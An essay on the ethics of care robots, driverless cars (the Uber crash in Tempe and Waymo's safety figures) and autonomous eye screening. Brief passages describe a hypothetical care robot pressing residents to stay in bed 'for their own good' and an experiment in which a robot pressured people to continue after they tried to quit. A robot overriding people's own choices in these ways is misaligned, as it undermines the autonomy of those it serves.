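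The Sparrows' argument doesn't work well for a resident who knows that a robotic seal is a machine and likes stroking it. It is stronger for a resident with dementia who believes that the seal is alive, though it seems odd to hold her to a duty to see the world accurately. The staff's duty to be honest with her would be a better basis for the objection. Leineweber and colleagues found indications that some benefits, such as lower stress and more conversation with relatives, may depend on accepting some deception. Researchers have not settled whether the benefits justify the deception.

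Care home residents may become attached to a robot that somebody else can alter or take away. In 2023 the company behind the companion chatbot Replika stopped it from holding erotic conversations. Users were so upset that the company felt it had to post suicide prevention information, and it later restored the feature for existing users. A care home that returns a robot at the end of a trial can cause a similar loss.

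A care robot might also restrain residents "for their own good". When a resident gets up at night, the robot might roll to the door, warn her that she could fall and ask her to go back to bed. This may well prevent a broken hip, but an adult who understands the danger is entitled to walk down the corridor anyway, and a care worker could have walked with her. A robot's request can be surprisingly hard to refuse. Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2016) told participants that they could quit a series of dull tasks at any time, but had a robot press them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Nearly half obeyed despite repeated protests.

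### Why information is not enough for consent

One remedy would be to explain the robot to each resident and ask whether she wants it. Berzuk and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at the University of Manitoba, argue that better information alone cannot make consent meaningful. They start from informed consent in medicine and research, which requires a person to understand the information as well as receive it. For example, a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not know that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

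They add two conditions that are hard for a social robot to meet. The first is congruence, meaning that the robot's appearance matches what it can do and the user's beliefs match the technical facts. A social robot always falls short of this to some extent, because it works by prompting people to respond to it as they would to a living thing. Infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults attribute intentions even to a moving stick. Explaining how the robot works doesn't stop this response, so a resident can know that it is only tracking her face and still feel that it is listening.

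The second condition is autonomy, meaning that the decision is the user's own. A social robot can weaken autonomy by combining automation bias with the obligation people feel to respond to a companion. In the experiment with the dull tasks, many participants thought the robot was broken or mistaken, and some said they obeyed because a robot could not respond to anything new. They gave in because they understood that it was a machine, so it is hard to see what further information would have helped them.

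Berzuk and colleagues want designers to limit false impressions to matters irrelevant to the user's choice, and to avoid influencing the decision to use the robot. They do not conclude that social robots are always wrong. They compare robot makers to bars, which have a legal duty to protect drunk customers because they profit from selling the drink, and argue that makers likewise should not leave users to protect themselves.

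The paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no original data. Obeying a robot in a brief experiment is also quite different from living with one. A critic could add that the same reasoning would invalidate people's consent whenever a charming care worker persuades them, which nobody believes. Berzuk and colleagues answer that two people can influence each other, while a robot only appears to have something at stake. This difference probably matters more for a robot that adapts to each resident than for one that recites a script.

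Parents of an autistic child may accept take-it-or-leave-it terms for a small humanoid robot because the child needs the help. A care home resident could be in a similar position. If the home has cut its night rounds because it has a robot, refusing the robot would leave her with no one to check on her. A better explanation of the robot's cameras would not give her a real choice, because that depends on how the home staffs its nights.

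### Who owns the robot

For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues asked 22 people about robots that coach users in mental wellbeing. They recruited three groups at events in Cambridge. Six visitors to a science festival tried a short exercise with either a child-like robot 90 cm tall or a toy-like one 36 cm tall, then gave interviews of about ten minutes. Twelve people at a conference for women in computer science and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science watched a video instead, and each of these two groups held a discussion of about 40 minutes.

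All participants filled in a worksheet on six issues: physical safety, data security, transparency, equality across users, emotional consideration and behaviour enforcement. The researchers had chosen not to record the conversations, so they used their notes to help group the answers into themes. They ended up with four questions. Is the robot safe, and how can people know that? Who is it built for and with? Who owns the robot and the data? Why use a robot?

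Participants pointed out that the worksheet did not directly ask how a robot fits into an organisation. The academics said they would not use the robot if their employer could see the data. They feared that an employer might make them "perform a type of wellness" and use the robot to silence complaints. Participants suggested that they might trust a healthcare provider more. So the same robot might be acceptable or threatening depending on who could read its records.

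The study cannot show how common these worries are, because it included only 22 people, all of whom had chosen to attend events at a university and none of whom lived in a care home. But the question about ownership also applies to the imaginary home, where a record that a resident fell at 3.10 and a worker arrived at 3.40 is information about both of them. A manager could use it to send help faster or to discipline the worker, even if the worker was busy with someone else. Leineweber and colleagues list the monitoring of care staff among the possible uses of these robots. The union at Kongsberg created its data shop stewards to look for such features before a system arrived.

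### Whether the robots saved labour

The anthropologist James Wright studied how robots affected care work. In MIT Technology Review (2023), he described more than 18 months of fieldwork in Japan since 2016, including time at a care home that was trying out three robots. Hug was a lifting machine, Paro a robotic seal that responds to sound and touch, and Pepper a humanoid that helped with recreation. In the Association for Anthropology, Gerontology and the Life Course's interview *Relatives and Robots*, Wright said he spent seven months there. He observed how staff worked before, during and after the trial.

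All three machines were meant to save care workers' time, but the home's director concluded that none had saved enough. "The care robots themselves required care," according to a passage on the research in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. Staff had to move, clean, start and operate the robots, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them during use and put them away afterwards. The robots also intruded on the parts of the job that staff found most meaningful.

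The same could easily happen in the imaginary home. Suppose the robot gives reminders that used to take staff an hour a day. If staff then spend 15 minutes a day charging and cleaning it, 20 minutes explaining it to residents and 40 minutes answering false alarms, they lose 15 minutes overall. A manager who counts only the reminders would record a saving and might cut a shift.

Wright's evidence about labour comes from one home and three machines, and a robot that needed less attention could do better. His descriptions of residents with Paro may support a more favourable judgement than the staff's, because a robot can comfort someone without saving any time. In a survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019, and Wright cited some evidence that robots often end up in a cupboard after a short time. These findings suggest that few homes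 had found care robots worthwhile, although high prices would also keep homes from buying them. Japan subsidises purchases by care homes, so taxpayers help pay for robots that go unused.

Residents also benefit from the work of people outside the home whom they never meet. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) point out that seemingly autonomous systems depend on poorly paid people who label images and sort items to prepare training data. If the imaginary robot recognises falls with software that learned from examples, someone probably had to mark which people in the pictures had fallen. As image recognition improves, the pictures left for people to label become harder, which Birhane and van Dijk connect with Bainbridge's ironies.

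The Centre for Care's *Are robots the solution to Japan's care crisis?* (2023), the announcement of a talk by Wright, discusses the issue in terms of productive and reproductive labour. Reproductive labour is the work of raising, feeding and looking after people, on which all other work depends. Buying a robot can move money from this work to manufacturing, because a home with a fixed budget cannot spend the same money on a care worker.

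The robots may also divide residents by income. "Price affects who it helps," one participant in Cambridge wrote. Expensive robots would go to people with money. If robots were cheap, richer families might pay for human company while poorer residents got the machine. Nobody would notice this division if each family judged only whether its own relative was content.

The table applies hazards from the literature to the three tasks of the imaginary robot.

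| Task | Resident | Workplace | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Dependence on a device that may break down | Extra work to supervise and clean it | Public money spent on robots that homes stop using |
| Monitoring | Loss of privacy and pressure to stay in bed | Managers can watch staff as well as residents | Nobody is clearly liable for a missed fall |
| Keeping company | Deception, attachment and fewer human visits | Weaker relationships between staff and residents | Human company may go to those who can pay |

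### Designing for more than the user

*Socially cognizant robotics* aims to bring this wider view into design. Dana, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society*, define it as a branch of technology that combines engineering with the methods of behavioural and social science. Human-centred robotics, in their account, deals with how a person and a robot interact, and they want to study how robots and society interact as well.

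The main idea is that people should be able to change how a robot behaves. They can do this while the robot is working, as when a resident tells it to leave her room, or more slowly through surveys, ethnographic fieldwork, court cases and regulation. Dana and colleagues expect every robot system to have unintended consequences that people may fully discover only after it is in use, so they want designers to plan for repeated revisions. Their ten questions for designers include whether the robot meets a critical social need, whether designers have talked to bystanders and managing organisations as well as customers, and whether people can bypass its automated decisions. Vekhter and Biswas (2023), in *Responsible Robotics*, likewise teach robotics students to consider labour relations and the feelings of the local community, because they think a focus on bias, fairness and privacy is too narrow.

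Wright's fieldwork is the kind of slow feedback Dana and colleagues have in mind. Designers who had watched a night shift would know that someone must clean the robot. But none of the ten questions is about who owns the robot or profits from it, and the list includes no right to refuse it. A company could still sell the robot after consulting residents and care workers and learning that they would prefer another care worker on the night shift.

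### Robot rights and human welfare

Some philosophers have asked whether people owe anything to robots themselves. Birhane and van Dijk think this question distracts from the harm that machines already do to people. They also reject it in principle, because they think robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They argue that being human means living through a body and among other people. Tools can become part of that life, as a cane does for a blind person, but they do not have lives of their own.

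Birhane and van Dijk therefore disagree even with Joanna Bryson, who wants people to treat robots as slaves so that concern for machines never displaces concern for humans. They also put humans first, but they reject the word "slave" because they think it can apply only to a being that can be dehumanised. They explain what is wrong with acting as a slave owner by citing Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving a stranger painful shocks. The stranger was an actor who was not hurt, but some participants were traumatised by what they thought they had done. Cruelty to a robot might similarly harm the person who is cruel, or society if it became common, without doing the robot any injustice.

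To show what they think should take priority, they cite the case of Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who was stuck in the road in 2019 because a delivery robot was blocking the ramp to the pavement. Asking whether banning the robot would infringe its rights, they write, would be like "protecting the gun instead of the victim".

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh have defended moral consideration for robots without assuming that machines will become conscious. According to Birhane and van Dijk, Gunkel argues that people have often denied rights to others, including slaves, women and foreigners, by declaring them less than human. He thinks that excluding machines because they are not human follows the same habit of thought, and that social robots are a reason to examine this habit because they share people's physical and emotional spaces. Coeckelbergh focuses on how people relate to robots,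 and regards seeing a robot as an intelligent other as no less valid than seeing it as a mere machine.

Birhane and van Dijk reply that listing oppressed people alongside robots demeans the people. This complaint about the comparison is fair, but it doesn't answer Gunkel's question about who gets to draw the line. They also claim that the debate takes attention from people in need, but they offer little evidence for this, and someone could care about both. On the other hand, Coeckelbergh's approach makes a robot's standing depend on how people see it, which a manufacturer can influence by giving the robot a sweet face and a soft voice.

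In a care home, the two sides might often agree about what to do. If a resident loves the robotic seal, staff shouldn't throw it into a cupboard in front of her. Coeckelbergh could object because of her relationship with the seal, and Birhane and van Dijk because of her distress. The two sides would disagree if someone wanted to protect the seal at a person's expense, for example by keeping it switched on for its own sake when a care worker needed the socket.

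### The case for the robots

Many of the dangers have a matching benefit. A monitor that invades one person's privacy may let another stay at home for years longer. Some people would rather have a machine's help with washing or using the toilet, because a machine cannot judge them. Leineweber and colleagues report the arguments that a robot can behave consistently whatever a person's race, age or gender, and that robots could lighten workloads and so reduce neglect or abuse by exhausted staff. In the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018), Kazuko Yamada, aged 84, called the robots "wonderful" after an exercise session with Pepper. She said that more people live alone now and that a robot could be someone to talk to.

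Relief from drudgery is a strong argument for some machines. In the care home Wright studied, 86% of the staff complained of back pain, and a resident who could not get up alone needed lifting eight times a day. A good lifting machine could spare workers injury without simulating companionship. Leineweber and colleagues noted that many supposed benefits of social robots come from tasks such as lifting, carrying or disinfecting door handles, which simpler machines could do. They also found it contradictory to claim that a social robot gives staff more time for conversation when its own job is conversation. But even carrying and dressing can be occasions for human contact. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn distinguishes care that aims at a result, such as a glass of water at the bedside, from care that consists in attending to a person. A robot can bring the water, but that is not enough if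 the resident also wants someone's attention.

The case for care robots is strongest where no human carer is available, as on an isolated farm or during a pandemic, and a person may otherwise have no one to talk to. Japan has struggled to find care staff for years. Tong (2025), in a consultancy's article, *Robots and the future of elderly care*, reports one applicant for every 4.25 nursing-sector jobs in December 2024. The researchers Vogt and Koenig describe how Japan has responded by recruiting carers from Southeast Asia, encouraging women and older people to take up care work, and introducing robots. Many care homes use several of these approaches at once. Wright (2019), in *Robots vs migrants?*, rejected the assumption that Japan must choose between migrant workers and robots.

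A shortage of carers depends partly on pay. In the home that Wright studied, low wages seemed to deter applicants more than the difficulty of the work. If nobody else is coming tonight, a robot may be the best option available to a resident, but the home's funders could still raise wages and hire someone for next year.

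## Driverless cars

Someone supervising a self-driving car at 45 mph has a few seconds to notice a problem and act, while a care worker who misses a robot's alert can often still help a few minutes later. Some companies keep a person on the loop, sitting in the driver's seat to watch the software and take over when it fails. Others have removed the driver, so nobody in the car can steer or brake.

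Engineers use a scale from the standards body SAE International to describe how driving is divided between the person and the software. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as on the mapped streets of one city. In 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Uber hoped the car would eventually drive itself, but at the time it still depended on a human supervisor.

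### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed her. The software had been in control for 19 minutes, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

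The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. That left enough time to stop, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
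| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and the usual behavior of that kind of object. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects with no history of moving. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

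The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the car gave the operator no warning when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if its maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision. It could not, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. By then the car was 0.2 seconds, or about 12 feet, from Herzberg, and it hit her at 39 mph.

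The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on, so engineers could solve the incompatibility.

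### What the operator could have done

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

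The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time. The crash therefore does not show that a human takeover was impossible, but the operator would have had to spot Herzberg without help from the car. If the car had sounded its alert as soon as it registered the emergency, an operator who needed one second to react would have had 0.2 seconds left to brake, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. An operator who waits for an alert is too late, so operators must watch the road as closely as drivers do while having almost nothing to do.

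*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in Vasquez's position. By the NTSB's timings, she did not need to, but she did need to keep watching the road for hours on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode. Bainbridge had described the difficulty of such monitoring in process plants, and the NTSB concluded from later research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They become worse as failures become rarer, so each improvement in Uber's software would have made the operator's job harder to do well.

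Uber also cut the number of people in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and Vasquez would probably not have watched television beside a colleague. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and mostly did so after someone had reported a problem. They caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had good reason to suspect that there were others.

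### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow reported for the Associated Press in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

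A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the company and its engineers. Vasquez fits this description only in part, because she could probably have prevented the death by putting her phone away, and she broke a rule she had been taught. A pilot who follows every procedure and is still blamed for a faulty instrument would be a much clearer example.

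But Vasquez controlled only her own behaviour that night. Uber decided how many operators would work alone, how often anyone would check on them, and what the car would do if they looked away. It employed 254 operators in Tempe, and with that many people doing a monotonous job on the same few routes, someone was almost certain to look away at a bad moment, though nobody could have predicted who. Punishing one person may make the others more careful for a while, but it doesn't change the job. Uber changed the job after the crash by putting two people in each car again, limiting time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installing cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay. Vasquez deserved some blame, but Uber deserved at least as much because it could have made these changes before the crash.

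Herzberg was not using the car or working for Uber, and she had not agreed to take part in a test. Arizona did not require a pre-testing safety review at which someone might have represented her interests.

### Waymo's record without drivers

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It later expanded to other cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Passengers choose the destination but take no part in the driving. Nobody in the car has to stay alert in case the software fails, which removes the supervision problem in Tempe. However, the car has to deal with its own failures, usually by stopping. Stopping in traffic is more dangerous than stopping a lift between floors, but much less dangerous than continuing to drive despite a failure.

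By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
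| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The largest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction is smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front but has less influence over whether it is hit from behind.

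The result depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo starts with police records of crashes in the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, which exclude motorways. It then divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles that people drove. Dividing the number of collisions by those miles would make human drivers look safer than they are in the comparison, because Waymo's own rate measures how often one of its cars is in a crash. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one collision in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles.

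Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo next gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Its own injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between the reductions Waymo claims in San Francisco (90%) and Phoenix (71%) therefore comes more from differences in the human injury rate than from differences in its own.

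The last step is to correct for unreported crashes. Waymo must tell federal regulators about even minor collisions, while human drivers often don't call the police. A federal estimate puts the unreported share of injury crashes at 32%, so the recorded human rate is divided by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The correction is a national average, and reporting may differ between cities. But Waymo applies no correction to the airbag figures, which also show a reduction of 82%, so under-reporting cannot explain most of the difference.

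### The insurers' study

A company's figures about its own safety need an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used federal reports for the automated cars and state police records for human drivers. To make the two comparable, they had to judge which of the automated cars' collisions an ordinary person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted any crash in which an airbag opened, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left.

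The researchers started with 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 in which automation was engaged, and judged that only 22% met this standard. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, so the human rate must have been about 4. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below the human rate, close to Waymo's own estimate.

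Waymo's advantage varied between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher. Waymo had only just begun to operate in Austin, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that the researchers warned about the small sample. At about four crashes per million miles, a fleet would average one crash in a quarter of a million miles, so a single extra crash would double its rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark there. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, though Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that differences in which collisions the police record may explain part of it.

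The study's choice of which crashes to count was independent of Waymo, but its mileage figures came from the company. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteered its mileage. The study also found 50 crashes that met its standard for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but without mileage nobody can tell whether those numbers are good or bad. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the results showed that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He thought current data collection was too weak to monitor a large expansion.

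### What the comparison cannot yet show

Neither set of results shows whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and says it has not driven enough miles to report them separately. If human-driven cars on similar streets had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would average about 2.7 in 271.3 million miles. Such a fleet would have none about 7% of the time by chance, since *e*^(−2.7) is about 0.07. Even a record of no fatal crashes would therefore not show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the fleet was safer. Deaths may well fall along with serious injuries, but a rare, catastrophic software fault might not appear in the data until the cars had driven much further.

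Another complaint, made in a Streetsblog USA headline, is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but careful drivers still can't tell from it whether to switch. To match Waymo, they would need an injury-crash rate of less than a fifth of the average.

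Robotaxis are also newer than most cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which lowers Waymo's injury figures because nobody is inside to be hurt. This doesn't lower the airbag figures, since airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

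Waymo's data come only from mapped city streets with no appreciable snow, a limit that analysts also raised in Quartz (2026). The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Waymo also combines results from many versions of its software, so a good average over several years doesn't guarantee that next month's version will be as safe.

### Should people still be allowed to drive?

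In 2017 the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that human driving should be banned once machines are safer. The law already forbids drunk driving, even by people who enjoy it and usually get home without hurting anyone, because it imposes a large and avoidable risk on others. If a machine can make the same journey at a small fraction of the risk, a sober person who insists on driving also imposes such a risk.

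At the benchmark rates in Waymo's figures, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on these streets would be in an injury crash about once in 27 years, and in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once in 480 years. A million such drivers would have about 2,100 of these serious crashes a year, compared with about 100 at Waymo's rate, though each driver may think their own risk is too small to justify a ban. Drunk driving raises the same conflict. Most drunk drivers also get home safely, but few people think this is a reason to allow it.

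One objection is that a ban on human driving would take away an important liberty. Driving lets people go where they want without asking a company for a ride or leaving a record of the journey. Some people also enjoy driving, but a private track would preserve only that enjoyment. The law would need to protect people's freedom to travel unobserved, for example by strictly limiting what operators may store and requiring them to carry everyone. Without these protections, a ban would reduce injuries but also give a few companies power over where people can go.

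A government should also consider milder measures first. Volvo's system in the Tempe simulations kept a human driver and used the machine as the backup, which avoids the supervision problem because boredom doesn't affect a machine. By Waymo's account, automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by only about an eighth. Better roads, lower speed limits and devices that stop drunk people from starting a car could reduce it further. A ban would be easier to defend if a large difference remained after these measures had been tried.

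The transition would be difficult even for someone who accepts the principle. The evidence so far supports only one company's cars in a few cities, while a ban on human driving would also cover snowy mountain roads and cars running other manufacturers' software. A faulty update could affect a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. If a regulator had to take the fleet off the road, people who had never learned to drive could not take over. Waymo points to a RAND Corporation model in which introducing automated cars early prevents more harm than waiting for better ones. That is a reason to allow the cars on the road, but it does not require forbidding anyone to drive.

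A ban on human driving would also burden some people more than others. A wealthy resident of central San Francisco could give up driving tomorrow with little inconvenience, but a cleaner who lives outside the service area and starts work at 5 am might lose their job. People who can't drive because of blindness, age or epilepsy already live with the restrictions that a ban would impose on everyone else, and they could gain a great deal from driverless cars even without a ban. A fair ban would have to wait until the service reached poor and rural districts at a price their residents could afford.

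### Beyond crashes per mile

A crash rate per mile also doesn't measure how much driving there is. A robotaxi lowers the risk if it replaces a car journey, but adds a car to the road if it replaces a walk or a bus ride. At Waymo's current crash rate, a robotaxi has to drive more than five miles, including empty miles, to produce as many expected injury crashes as one mile of human driving. Replacing car journeys therefore leaves a wide margin of safety, but there is none if the passengers would otherwise have taken a bus that was running anyway. Waymo argues that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but this is not quite the right test, because the effect depends on which journeys robotaxis replace.

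These statistics leave out the work that taxi drivers lose. If a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year, Waymo's 271.3 million miles equal almost 6,800 years of full-time work, or about eight years for each injury crash avoided. This overstates the loss if some passengers would not otherwise have taken a taxi, and drivers are also among the people spared injuries. The passengers and the company receive most of the benefit, while the driver loses an income and may still owe money on a car. Few people would keep a dangerous job just to provide wages, but a city that welcomes the service could tax it to pay for retraining or compensation.

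When a Waymo car meets an uncommon situation, it can contact a remote human agent for information that helps it interpret its surroundings. Waymo says this has been part of the design from the beginning and is one of the reasons it could expand safely. It also says an independent audit found that the arrangement follows industry best practice and that the cars are still autonomous. The cars covered the 271.3 million miles without a driver on board but may have had remote human help, so the safety record reflects the work of the agents as well as the software.

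The ethics of this work depend on details that a crash rate does not measure. A company can hire remote agents in a city or country where wages are lower, so the people who help the cars may have no connection with the places where they drive. Answering a question while a car waits is also a different job from acting while it is moving. An agent joins partway through a journey, without the knowledge of the road that a driver builds up over several minutes. If an agent misreads a few seconds of video and someone is hurt, the company could blame the agent, as prosecutors blamed Vasquez. To judge whether that was fair, an investigator would need to know what the agent could see, how long they had to answer and how many other cars were waiting.

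## Eye screening without a doctor

Robotaxis compete with human drivers who would have made the same journeys, but in medicine a machine may make decisions about patients who would not otherwise have seen a doctor. Screening for diabetic eye disease is the best-studied example.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms at first, and treatment works best before they appear, so doctors recommend regular eye exams. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the schedule, and more than 24,000 people a year lose vision to the disease, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

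### How the machine decides

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, moves the exam to the clinic where patients already go for their diabetes. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. Software checks within seconds whether the pictures are good enough and, if they aren't, prompts the staff member to take new ones. After three failed attempts, the staff member puts in drops to widen the pupils and tries again.

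A second program then checks the pictures for signs of disease such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It has a separate detector for each kind of damage, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to come back for another test in 12 months.

No clinician reads the eye pictures before the patient gets the result. If the machine refers someone by mistake, a specialist will examine the eye before treating it and can correct the error, but when it misses the disease, probably nobody will look at that eye again for a year.

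The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first diagnostic AI system that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

### The trials

Abràmoff and his colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites in 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the machine's results. The maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

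The machine flagged 173 of the 198 participants who had more than mild disease. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with that level of disease whom it flagged) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without it whom it cleared) was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The machine flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

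These figures come from 819 people. The researchers could not analyse another 73, including 40 for whom the reading centre had no complete grading. If the machine had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been about 81%. By comparison, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies that used the same grading standard. The comparison is rough because the patients were different.

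In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested whether using a machine gets more people examined. They randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to a machine exam during a clinic visit or to a referral to an eye-care provider, along with some education about why the exam mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the machine group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

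The 100% figure is less surprising because those patients were already in the building. The machine flagged 25 of them, and 16 of the 25 later saw a specialist. A retina specialist who reviewed the pictures found no missed cases but put specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms. The FDA has not cleared the system for patients this young.

The third trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023), measured specialists' time at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where three retina specialists had far more patients than they could see. The researchers randomised 105 clinic days. Every eligible patient who consented had the machine exam, but the result determined what happened next on only 51 of the days. On those days, 331 patients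 with a clear result went home without seeing a specialist.

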